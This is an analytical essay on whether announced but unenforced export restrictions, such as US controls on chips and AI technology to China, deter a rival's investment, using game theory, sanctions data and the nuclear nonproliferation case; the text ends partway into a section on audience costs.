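# Do Declared but Unenforced Technology Export Restrictions Deter a Rival's Investment?

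## What an unenforced export restriction is and what it might change

An export restriction is a government rule that limits what firms may sell or send abroad. States have long used such rules to keep technology from rivals. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans tried to get around the ban with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The best-known restrictions today are those the United States places on exports of advanced computer chips and chipmaking machines to China.

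A government can also announce a restriction and then not apply it. Announcing a restriction is easy, but enforcing it reduces sales for the country's own exporters and can bring retaliation. If the announcement alone could persuade a rival to hold back its investment, the government would get the result without these harms. Scholars of sanctions call the state that declares a restriction the sender, and the state whose access it would cut the target. The programme is the advanced-technology effort that the sender wants the target not to pursue, such as a chip industry or a military AI system.

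### How a restriction works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, applies a control list of goods, software and technologies, many of which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. An exporter looks up the item and destination and, if the rules require a licence for that combination, must apply before shipping. Commerce decides, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Disputes between departments go through three committees and can reach the president.

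Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The best known is the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms and organisations. Selling to them can require a licence even for ordinary goods that are not on the control list.

Exporters who ignore the rules face administrative penalties from the licensing agencies and criminal penalties through the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service. These penalties fall mainly on sellers. The target state is not fined, so a restriction hurts it only if the goods stop arriving. Enforcement therefore means stopping the restricted exports by refusing licences and by catching and punishing firms that ship without them.

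### Four ways to declare a restriction without enforcing it

A sender may only threaten or propose a restriction. On October 10, 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that the United States would put export controls on "any and all critical software" from November 1, in reply to new Chinese curbs on rare earths, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens tech export limits, new 100% tariff on Chinese imports* (2025). Later that month, officials were still considering a plan that would have covered products containing American software or made with it, from laptops to jet engines, according to The Nightly's *US considers broad software curbs on China*. No rule for American software firms followed, and on November 1 the administration announced a trade deal instead, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

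A sender may also publish a rule and then suspend or withdraw it. In the same dispute, China on October 9 required foreign companies to get special approval before shipping rare earths, the metals used in magnets, chips and jet engines. About three weeks later, the White House said China would in effect suspend the additional controls (Lowenkron 2025). The main American cases are the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the blacklist to firms at least half owned by blacklisted buyers. The Affiliates Rule is due to return on January 10, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

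In other cases the rule is in force, but the licensing office approves most of the exports it covers. The Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, in December 2020. From November 2020 to April 2021, it approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. SMIC's suppliers received more than 90% of the licences they requested. These totals overstate the leniency. Commerce said that exporters use only about half of all licences, and 80 of the Huawei approvals and 121 of the SMIC ones covered non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because of who was buying. The figures could therefore reflect either a rule that blocks very little or one that blocks only a narrow range of sensitive goods.

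Finally, a rule can be in force but poorly policed. During the Cold War, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1987 American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, recounts that investigators found Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of the rules. AI chips now raise the same problem. The National Law Review notes allegations that a Singapore-based partner of the chipmaker Nvidia diverted chips to China.

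### Deterrence, compellence and denial

The vocabulary for threats of this kind comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) treats his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* as the start of sustained modern study of the subject. Deterrence means persuading a target not to do something by making it expect a worse outcome if it does. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something, such as stop or retreat. The two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A threatener can wait after making a deterrent threat, but to compel, it often has to start harming the target and continue until the target acts, because it may have no other way to show that it is committed.

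Schelling's example involves cutting off supplies. In June 1945, French forces had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The message worked, but the French depended entirely on those supplies and Truman enforced his rule.

China is already making chips and training AI models, so an American declaration meant to halt that work is an attempt at compellence, even when officials call it deterrence. On Schelling's account, words alone are least effective for compellence. A declaration can more easily deter a step that China has not yet taken, such as building a new type of factory.

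Unlike deterrence, denial makes a programme harder by physically withholding what it needs, whatever the target believes. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force, which succeeds when it is used, from the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve. In his example, a jail meant to confine criminals succeeds if it holds many prisoners, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds if it holds few. By the same reasoning, a denial policy succeeds when it blocks many shipments, and a deterrent succeeds when there are none to block.

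A restriction that is only threatened, or that has been suspended, withholds nothing, so the target can buy the same chips after the announcement as before. If its investment changes, the cause must be a change in what is expected by its government, its firms, or the foreign suppliers who might drop a customer early to be safe. A rule that the sender weakens by granting licenses or policing badly still withholds something. The Commerce Department did not approve about three in ten requests to supply Huawei, and smuggled goods may cost more than legal ones. When investment falls under such a rule, fear and partial denial are both possible explanations.

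Four letters help to keep the target's expectations apart:

- B is the target's net benefit from the programme, after its costs but before counting any cut-off.
- L is what the target loses if the sender does cut it off.
- q1 is the target's estimate of the chance of being cut off if it pursues the programme.
- q0 is its estimate of the same chance if it refrains.

A target may suspect that the sender will cut it off whatever it does, to stay ahead. Schelling argues that a threat needs a matching assurance, because pain that comes either way gives the victim no reason to comply. Even a frightening announcement gives the target no new reason to hold back if it raises q1 and q0 by the same amount, because being cut off becomes equally more likely whether or not the target invests.

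### What the target can do with its money

"Investment" here covers at least three kinds of spending, which need not rise or fall together. The target can spend on the programme itself, on its own replacements for inputs the sender might withhold (substitution investment), or on stockpiling, which means buying more of the foreign inputs than it needs while they are still on sale.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a target spends 100 on an AI programme, 10 on developing its own chips and 5 on reserves of imported ones. The sender announces a restriction but does not enforce it. The next year the target spends 90, 25 and 15. Programme spending has fallen by a tenth, so the threat deterred some investment. But total spending has risen from 115 to 130, so an analyst who saw only the total would conclude that the threat had backfired. Chip imports may also rise because the target is stockpiling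 in response to the threat, and an observer could easily mistake that rise for proof that the target did not take the threat seriously.

There is a good economic reason to expect this split. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) model power as the ability to make refusing worse for the target than complying. A threat to withhold an input has force only when the target has no close substitute. For example, a threat to withhold the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips, has power over China only to the extent that China can neither buy nor build something similar. But a target can prepare for a threat it expects. In an extension of the model, producers choose what to make before any threat arrives, and the prospect of a cut-off leads them to move some production home, which in the terms above means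 spending money now to make L smaller.

Stockpiling is an especially practical response to an unenforced restriction because the target has been warned but can still buy the technology. Once the sender enforces the rule, the chance to buy ahead largely disappears.

Some projects are hard to classify because the classification depends on what worries the sender. A Chinese factory for AI chips counts as substitution if the sender is worried about Chinese AI models, since the factory replaces imported chips, but it is part of the programme the sender wants to deter if the worry is the Chinese chip industry. Anyone who claims that a threat "reduced investment" therefore has to specify which investment the sender cared about.

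### The rival answers

People give four answers about what such declarations do: they deter investment, they do nothing, they signal resolve without changing investment, or they speed up the target's self-sufficiency. The first and last could both be right, because a threat could shrink the target's programme while increasing its search for substitutes. Investment would be the same under the second and third, which differ only on what the target comes to believe about the declarer's resolve.

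The case for deterrence rests on Schelling's remark that "successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out." On this view, a lack of enforcement need not mean the threat failed, since a threat that worked would leave no blocked shipments. For a threat to work, q1 must be well above q0, and L must be large compared with B. But a bluff that the target ignored and the sender then dropped would also leave no blocked shipments, so supporters need direct evidence that the target held back.

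Those who think such declarations do nothing point to the technology that is still exported. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman at the time, concluded that the licensing bureau had allowed a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies under Communist Party control. McCaul was campaigning for stricter controls, and the Huawei figures show how approvals can look worse than they are. The argument is still serious, because a target that keeps receiving the goods will put q1 close to zero. A threat can also be empty because L is small, even if the sender fully intends to carry it out. Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, uses the label "Hollow Threat" for restrictions where the sender neither controls the supply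 chain nor has other suppliers on its side, and gives the limits on encryption technology in the 1990s as an example.

A third group sees the declaration as a message about resolve, meaning the sender's willingness to bear the cost of enforcement. Giumelli, a sanctions scholar, argued in evidence published by the British government that sanctions can coerce a target, constrain it or send a signal, and that it is hard to give them a single rating for "effectiveness". A declaration that fails to coerce might still be useful in negotiations. The Wire China (2025) described American export controls in Trump's second term as bargaining chips in trade talks, and an analyst quoted by Michigan Public called China's rare-earth curbs "a powerful negotiating tool". The target may take such a message seriously and still invest as before, because B is too large to give up or because it expects the same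 treatment either way. A sender that publishes a rule and suspends it within weeks shows both that it can write the rule and that it will trade it away, which leaves its resolve unclear.

The last answer is that the threat makes the rival stronger. Goswami concludes that withholding technology may mainly split world markets and hasten the creation of alternatives. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Huawei, after the American restrictions, turned to its own innovation, widened its range of products and built its own operating system. But those restrictions were at least partly enforced. When the sender enforces nothing, domestic makers of substitutes still have to compete with better imports, which should weaken the push towards self-sufficiency. However, the target also keeps its access to foreign machines and components that it can use to build substitutes, and it has more time to build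 them. Evidence from enforced restrictions cannot show which of these effects is larger.

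## When a threat alone changes the target's choice

A target may hold back from a programme even if it thinks the sender probably won't enforce its restriction, because a modest chance of a large loss can outweigh the gain from going ahead. A three-move game shows how large the chance and the loss have to be.

### The threat game

1. The sender threatens to cut the target off if it pursues the programme.
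2. The target pursues the programme or refrains.
3. The sender enforces the restriction or lets it drop.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, because the target's best choice depends on what the sender will do next. If slowing the target is worth 30 to the sender and enforcement costs it 40 in lost exports and retaliation, the sender will back down, and a target that knows both figures can ignore the threat. If enforcement costs only 20, the sender will enforce the restriction. The target then compares B, its gain from the programme, with L, its loss from the cut-off, and does not invest if L is larger.

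A real target does not know the sender's costs. It has to estimate the chance of enforcement, for instance from what the sender did after earlier threats, and that estimate is q1. Refraining carries some risk too, q0, because the sender may cut the target off anyway. On average the target can expect:

- B − q1 × L if it pursues the programme
- −q0 × L if it refrains

Refraining is the better choice when −q0 × L is greater than B − q1 × L. Rearranging gives the condition for the threat to work:

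(q1 − q0) × L > B

The left-hand side is the expected penalty for pursuing the programme, over and above the risk that the target runs in any case.

Suppose L is 100, B is 20, q1 is 0.42 and q0 is 0.14. Pursuing the programme raises the target's expected loss by 0.28 × 100, or 28, which is more than the benefit of 20. The target's average payoff is −22 if it pursues the programme and −14 if it refrains. It therefore refrains, even though it believes there is a 58% chance that the sender would do nothing if it went ahead.

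The result is fragile, though. If the target comes to see a 25% chance of a cut-off even when it refrains, the penalty drops to 17 and the target goes ahead, although the threat is as believable as before. If the target finds substitutes that halve L, the penalty drops to 14 and it also goes ahead.

The condition assumes, for simplicity, that the target cares only about average results, that the programme is all or nothing, and that a cut-off hurts the target equally whether or not it has a programme. The last assumption often fails for chips, as the comparison with nuclear weapons will show.

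According to *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005), a threat fails if the target does not find it credible, if the sanction would hurt the target less than giving in, or if the target expects the sanction whatever it does. In the notation used here, these failures correspond to a low q1, an L too small compared with B, and a q0 close to q1.

In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Eaton and Engers modelled sanctions that harm the sender as well as the target, as an export ban does. They found that such sanctions can still win concessions, and that the threat alone can be enough if the sanction depends on what the target does next. How much the target concedes typically depends on how much the sanction would harm each side, even if the sender never imposes it. An exporting country's potential losses from a ban can therefore weaken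 its threat.

### Why successful threats are hard to see

Now suppose the sender makes the same threat to three targets. L, q1 and q0 are the same as before, so each target faces an expected penalty of 28. The targets differ only in how much they would gain from the programme.

| Target's B | Expected penalty | Target's choice | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | Refrains | No programme and no sanction |
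| 20 | 28 | Refrains | No programme and no sanction |
| 40 | 28 | Pursues | A sanction, and a programme that continues |

Suppose the sender enforces the restriction against the third target, and the whole loss falls at once, for example because factories stand idle while firms look for new suppliers. Stopping the programme would not recover the 100, so the target continues for the sake of the 40. An analyst who counts only imposed sanctions will find a single case, a failure, although the threat worked on two of the three targets. Researchers call this distortion the selection effect.

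The third target carries on only because it cannot recover its loss. If stopping would lift the sanction and undo the damage, it should give in as soon as the sender acts, since 100 is more than 40. It went ahead initially because it thought enforcement was unlikely. Hovi and colleagues argue that imposed sanctions work only if the target underestimated the sanction or the sender's determination, or wrongly believed that giving in would not help, and then discovers its mistake.

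The selection effect probably helped to give sanctions their poor reputation. In the best-known early count, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged 34% of 116 cases successful. Robert Pape, a political scientist, reviewed the same cases and accepted only 4% as successes. Hovi and colleagues point out that senders had imposed sanctions in all but five of those cases, so the count left out nearly every threat that worked by itself.

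Daniel Drezner tried to correct for this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He studied cases in which the United States had threatened sanctions to make other countries lower trade barriers, enforce labour standards or protect the environment. According to Hovi and colleagues, he found that the United States got its way much more often when a dispute ended at the threat stage than when it imposed sanctions. This is evidence of the hidden successes the theory predicts. But most governments would give up an import barrier much more readily than a strategic industry, so the effect may not be as large for advanced technology.

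Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou added uncertainty on both sides in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (2004). *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) explains that in games of this kind, each side knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. The target cannot tell whether the sender is determined or bluffing. The sender cannot tell whether B is 20 or 40, so it may threaten a target that was never going to give in. A failed threat therefore doesn't prove that the sender lacked resolve.

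A sender could also misuse the selection effect to claim any number of successes, because the two targets that held back in the example look exactly like countries that never wanted the programme. To show that a threat worked, researchers need an independent way to tell which countries had a reason to fear it.

### What the records of threats show

The largest collection is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set, which covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. A threat can be a spoken warning from an official, a draft bill aimed at the target, or a law that will impose sanctions if the target takes a specified action. Coders also record whether the sender imposed the sanction and what the target then did.

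TIES leaves out restrictions that come without a demand. This limits its use for studying technology controls, because a sender that only wants to slow a rival down may never name anything the rival could do to escape the restrictions. The data set also leaves out states that held back because they expected a threat that no one had yet made.

Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, analysed 625 threats from the TIES dataset. The target gave in, fully or partly, to 134 of them (21.4%). Senders then imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and 93 of those sanctions (32.6%) worked. Imposed sanctions therefore seem to succeed more often than threats, which looks like the reverse of Drezner's result.

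The difference comes partly from which cases are counted. Drezner compared cases that ended at the threat stage with cases that went further. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, 340 cases ended without a sanction. Threats succeeded in 134 of these, or 39%, which is slightly more often than imposed sanctions did. In the other 206, the target held out and the sender dropped the matter. But a government deciding whether to make a threat should look at the 21.4%, because it cannot know in advance which threats it will have to carry out.

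The 206 abandoned threats, a third of the sample, are the closest cases in TIES to a declared restriction that the target ignored and the sender never enforced.

#### The cost to the target

The clearest finding on threats concerns L, which Walentek and colleagues measured with TIES ratings of the expected cost to the target. Coders had rated this cost as minor, major or severe from news coverage at the time. In 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9, so a threat with a 30% chance of working at minor cost would have about a 72% chance at major cost. Walentek and colleagues counted negotiated settlements as successes, a looser standard than Morgan and Kobayashi's.

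This supports the basic logic of the condition, since a larger L raises the expected penalty. However, coders rated at least three-quarters of the expected costs in TIES as minor, so the estimate depends on a fairly small number of serious threats. Higher costs also helped imposed sanctions succeed, and Walentek and colleagues found no clear difference between the effect of cost on threats and its effect on imposed sanctions.

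The study also measured how closely allied the sender and target were by counting the alliances that linked them, directly or through other states. Threats worked better than imposed sanctions between direct allies, but worse than sanctions between more distantly linked states. This is probably because allies know each other well enough to judge whether a threat is serious. Rivals have fewer such ties, so the results give a government little reason to expect that threats alone will influence a rival.

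#### Do senders and targets respond to each other?

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments reason about each other as game theory assumes. They took their predictions from a 1999 model by Morgan and A. C. Miers. In that model, the target gets one more move after the sender imposes the sanction and can either comply or stand firm. A weak target would comply at that point and a tough one would not, but the sender cannot tell which it is facing.

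A weak target therefore has a reason to hold out and pass itself off as tough. The sender, in turn, has a reason to impose sanctions some of the time, to make this kind of bluffing risky. In equilibrium it does so just often enough that a weak target gains nothing on average by holding out. If a weak target that holds out and then complies suffers a fraction *a* of the full loss L, the sender should impose sanctions with probability:

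B / (B + a × L)

With B at 20, L at 100 and *a* at 0.1, this comes to 20/30, or 67%. If L doubles to 200, it falls to 50%. Oddly, the model predicts that once a target has held out, the sender should be less likely to impose a sanction that would hurt it badly. A target willing to defy such a painful threat is probably tough, and a sender gains nothing from sanctioning a tough target.

In the data, however, senders were more likely to follow through when the expected cost to the target was high. The model also predicts that threats will work better when the issue matters more to the sender, but in the data they worked worse. Threats that would be costly for the sender failed more often, as predicted, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Morgan and Kobayashi added control variables. Their overall conclusion stayed the same when they dropped trade disputes, counted negotiated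 settlements as successes, and corrected for the selection of cases at each stage.

Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory assumes, and suggest looking at the firms that do the trading. They argue that declaring a sanction is practically meaningless unless the sender has the legal means to investigate and prosecute firms that ignore it. Even then, most of the cost comes early, while firms find new partners or new lines of business, and once they have adjusted, the target has little reason to give in. On this account, a target that would rather concede than face real sanctions may still hold out at first to see whether the sender will enforce them.

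This probably doesn't refute the threat game, because the measures are crude. Morgan and Kobayashi treated an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or the supply of weapons to others, and they classed expected costs only as minor or more than minor. Such issues are often vital to the target as well, so a high B could explain why the threats failed. Governments also need to calculate much less to meet the condition for refraining than to follow the full model, since a target has to weigh its own gain against its own expected loss but does not have to work out an optimal rate of bluffing.

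Their analysis controlled for how clearly the sender stated what the target had to do to avoid sanctions, and threats succeeded more often when the sender was clear. This fits the condition well, because a target that does not know which conduct will bring the penalty has little reason to think q0 is lower than q1.

### The threat of sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest technological parallel. Like a state developing advanced chips, a state seeking nuclear weapons must decide whether to fund a long, expensive programme that a powerful supplier of other goods opposes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that American threats had stopped many states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, and that the selection effect had hidden this success.

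Miller's explanation is based on laws that Congress began passing in the 1970s, which mandated penalties for countries that violated non-proliferation norms, as he recounts in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, dates the start of the policy to 1976 and describes it as making military and economic support conditional on forgoing nuclear weapons. Earlier governments could also threaten sanctions, but had no steady record of using them. The laws raised q1, the probability of a cut-off if a state went ahead.

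The change gave Miller a way to look for deterred states. If the threat worked, it should have had the most effect on states that depended heavily on the United States, and only after it became credible. He tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and added a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions. His measure of dependence covers trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country, so it serves as a measure of L.

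Dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy began. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that deterrence by sanctions "largely accounts for" the decline in proliferation over time. According to Brown University, nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The comparison between dependent and independent states is better evidence of the threat's effect than these counts, which also reflect everything else that changed in the period.

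Imposed sanctions have a much worse record. In a roundtable review of Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report that sanctions halted existing nuclear programmes in only three of 22 cases (14%). Miller's theory predicts a low figure because the vulnerable states have already dropped out, and those that remain mostly have little to lose from an American cut-off.

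South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions that support the argument. Both began nuclear weapons programmes before the laws of the 1970s, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and both gave them up under American pressure. Hovi and colleagues would expect such targets to give in late, because they depended on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Both also faced serious military threats, which makes it harder to argue that they stopped because they had no use for the bomb.

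Julia Macdonald, one of the roundtable's reviewers, suggests that Taiwan's government may have believed the earlier American threats and continued its programme anyway. It may have feared that the United States would abandon it whatever it did, or hoped to keep the programme secret. If so, a higher q1 was only part of what changed its mind. Macdonald would like more evidence of what the threatened governments believed. The same gap affects most claims about deterrence, because a government's compliance doesn't show why it complied.

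### Other explanations for nuclear restraint

#### Controls on supply

In the mid-1970s, as Congress was passing its sanctions laws, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Some states may therefore have held back because they could not buy what they needed, which would be denial rather than deterrence. Macdonald raises this difficulty but notes in Miller's defence that Miller never claimed sanctions were the only cause, and that some accounts find the group had little effect before the 1990s.

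Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, goes further and doubts that American policy was as effective as Miller believes, because supply controls were weak. The technology had civilian uses, and many governments and firms were eager to sell it. But this weakness also helps Miller's case in one respect. If states could still buy the technology, something else must explain why so few started weapons programmes, and fear of sanctions is a plausible explanation.

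#### Soviet cooperation

Andrew Coe argues in the same roundtable that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman had earlier proposed in a paper that the two superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because each would lose influence if its allies acquired them. Miller replies in his book that such theories cannot explain why the United States came to oppose proliferation by every state, including its friends. Coe answers that the paper's purpose was to explain this.

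Their disagreement is mainly about where American policy came from, but it also affects how much of the outcome to attribute to the American threat. A state that lost American support could not simply turn to the Soviet Union for help with a bomb, so Soviet policy made the threat more powerful than it would have been alone.

#### American protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States that depend on the United States often have its military protection, and a protected state has less need of its own bomb. In the game's terms, B may be low in the same countries where L is high. The timing in Miller's data weakens this objection, because the United States was protecting allies long before 1976, yet dependence was associated with restraint mainly after the threat became credible. Protection may still have mattered in individual cases.

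Matthew Fuhrmann points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Miller accounted for whether each state had ratified it and found a similar pattern. Fuhrmann still worries that the treaty may have changed expectations even among states that did not join. Because it took effect only six years before the American policy began, it will be hard to separate their effects by comparing periods statistically.

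#### Uneven enforcement

The United States made many exceptions to its threat. Sarkar lists waivers by President Carter that let nuclear fuel shipments to India continue after a 1978 non-proliferation law, and American neglect of Pakistan's weapons programme during the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. Miller accepts the facts about Pakistan but argues that the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets, so the lapse did not show a lack of commitment to non-proliferation. These exceptions suggest that a threat can deter vulnerable states without being applied every time. But Washington did impose sanctions often enough to provide a data set, so the nuclear case can't show whether a threat that is never enforced would deter anyone.

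### How far the nuclear case applies to a large rival

Unlike the states that Miller thinks the threat deterred, China does not receive American military aid, host American troops or rely on American protection. Miller's theory predicts that sanctions will have little effect on states outside the American sphere, and he found that all recent seekers of nuclear weapons came from that group. But China trades heavily with the United States and its allies, and it still needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines. It is therefore exposed to American pressure, though in fewer ways than Taiwan or South Korea was in the 1970s.

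This narrower kind of leverage also lasts only as long as the sender leads the market. The Belfer Center has warned that as the American nuclear industry shrinks, the United States is less able to use peaceful nuclear trade to enforce non-proliferation.

Miller also credits the threat only with deterring states from *starting* weapons programmes. China's chip and AI programmes already exist, so the relevant figure for them is the three successes in 22 cases. His finding on deterrence applies only to steps that China has not yet taken.

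The penalty also differs. The United States threatened would-be nuclear powers with the loss of aid and trade that they valued for other reasons. A threat to withhold AI chips mostly endangers the AI programme itself, which limits L. Suppose a target must spend 30 on a programme that will then be worth 50, so B is 20. If a cut-off would ruin the programme, L is 50. A target that never started would lose nothing, provided it had no other use for the chips. The threat then works only if q1 is above 40%. If the target's own chips could save half of the programme's value, L falls to 25 and q1 must be above 80%.

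If the sender also threatens to withdraw unrelated aid worth 100, and the target is sure of keeping that aid if it refrains, then a cut-off that ruined the programme would bring its total loss to 150. A q1 of about 13% would be enough to deter it. This is a strong reason to expect a threat confined to one technology to deter less than the nuclear threats did, even if the target finds both equally believable. A chip cut-off would harm more than the programme, because chips have other uses, from video games to ordinary business computing. But a target that doubts the sender will spare it may expect to lose those uses even if it refrains.

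Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue the bomb, although such programmes make it technically easier to build one. He argues that outsiders can monitor these programmes because they involve foreign purchases, visible sites and usually safeguards. The state also has more to lose, since sanctions could cripple its electricity programme, and it could keep its reactors by giving up the bomb.

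With AI, military and commercial uses are hard to separate. The same chips can train either kind of model, and a company's progress on commercial models can help an army with military ones. If the sender demands that China hold back from advanced AI in general, B includes the profits of a whole industry and whatever it adds to the rest of the economy. Limiting the demand to military AI would lower B by leaving out those profits, but it would also make it much harder for the sender to tell whether China had complied.

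## Credibility: what non-enforcement tells the target

In the threat game, the target's choice depends partly on q1, its estimate of the chance of a cut-off if it goes ahead. The target has to infer q1 from what the sender announces, what the sender loses by announcing it, and what the sender does when someone breaks the rule. For simplicity, suppose there are two kinds of sender: a resolute one that usually enforces its restrictions and an irresolute one that usually doesn't. The target can learn about the sender's resolve from a declaration only if one kind is more likely to make it than the other.

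### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. An official's warning at a press conference comes close. A government that would enforce a restriction and one that would not both want the target to hold back, so both have reason to issue the same warning, and the target cannot tell from the warning which kind of government it faces.

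Cheap talk can still carry some information when the two sides' interests overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed party that sends a message to another party, whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the informed party reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, talk in the model is more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

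Suppose the danger a technology poses to the sender is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. To avoid a quarrel, the target is willing to hold back by exactly that amount, but the sender always wants 10 more. The sender would exaggerate an exact figure, so the target can't trust one, but it can trust a statement that the danger is "below 30" or "above 30". The target responds by holding back 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A sender whose true figure is 30 wants 40, halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Senders below 30 prefer the first message, and senders above 30 prefer the second. If the sender wanted 25 more than the target was willing to give, the target couldn't believe any message.

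Rivals in advanced technology usually have strongly opposed interests, since the sender wants the target's programme stopped and the target wants it to succeed. The target should therefore learn little about the sender's resolve from words alone. It may learn more about what the restrictions are meant to cover, because a sender that wants compliance has little reason to mislead the target about which chips or machines are of concern.

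### What a declaration costs the sender

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways to make a threat more believable than talk, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money now that it cannot recover, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later, but only if it backs down.

The earlier sender backs down because it would lose 10 more than it gains by enforcing. If it ties its hands so that it would lose 15 by backing down, enforcing becomes the smaller loss, so it will enforce. Sinking 15 up front would not change its choice, because it loses that amount whether or not it enforces.

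A sunk cost works only by revealing what the sender already wanted. A government that values slowing the target at 60 might spend 35 on a signal that would persuade the target to hold back, but one that values it at 30 would not. A target that sees the sender spend 35 can therefore infer that it faces the first government.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. The equivalent risk with an export restriction is that the sender has to enforce a ban it would rather have dropped. Fearon also noted as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

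Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more types. Fearon's types differ in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on carrying out the threat, which gives four combinations. Installment costs are future costs that the sender will pay in any case, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are ones it pays now but can offset if it follows through. Quek's examples of these include bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly. Applied to an export rule, the four types look like this:

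| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | Example for an export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Orders lost when customers hear of the rule and change suppliers; a fight with exporters' lobbyists |
| Installment | Later | None | A long-term contract for running the licensing system |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | The embarrassment of publicly stopping a rule that has an automatic start date |
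| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Inspectors and chip-tracing systems that are useful only if it enforces the rule |

Lost orders are weaker evidence of a government's resolve than they appear, because firms bear most of the losses. They show resolve only if the government cares about those firms and expected the losses when it published the rule. A lobbying fight is stronger evidence, because officials can see how it is hurting them and could give in at any point.

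Officials can back down from a restriction that has no start date by letting the matter drop, but one with an automatic start date takes effect unless they publicly stop it. The date commits officials only to the extent that publicly stopping the rule is painful for them, and the suspensions of 2025–2026 suggest that it often isn't very painful.

A law that mandates penalties can bind a government more firmly. Eaton and Engers's model of sanctions assumes that the sender can commit itself, but Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding economic sanctions* that this ability may depend on the sender's sunk costs, laws and institutions. The American non-proliferation laws of the 1970s are an example, although presidents could still waive some of the penalties.

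Quek tested the four types of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than a threat with no cost when they were set at 10, but not at 2. Reducible costs made it more believable at both levels.

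This suggests that even a modest investment in inspectors could persuade a target more than a modest loss of sales. But the participants were judging an abstract threat of war and were given its exact cost, whereas a real target has to estimate the cost. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs. Sinking costs was therefore evidence of resolve, but their opponents were no more likely to give way in response.

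The types also mix in practice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, and found that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. A published export rule also combines the two, so a target would be unwise to assume that a sender means its threat just because the threat was expensive to make.

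### Do leaders pay for backing down?

The best-known way for leaders to tie their hands is to threaten in public. If they then back down, voters or legislators may punish them, and political scientists call these penalties audience costs. Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs help democracies in particular make believable threats.

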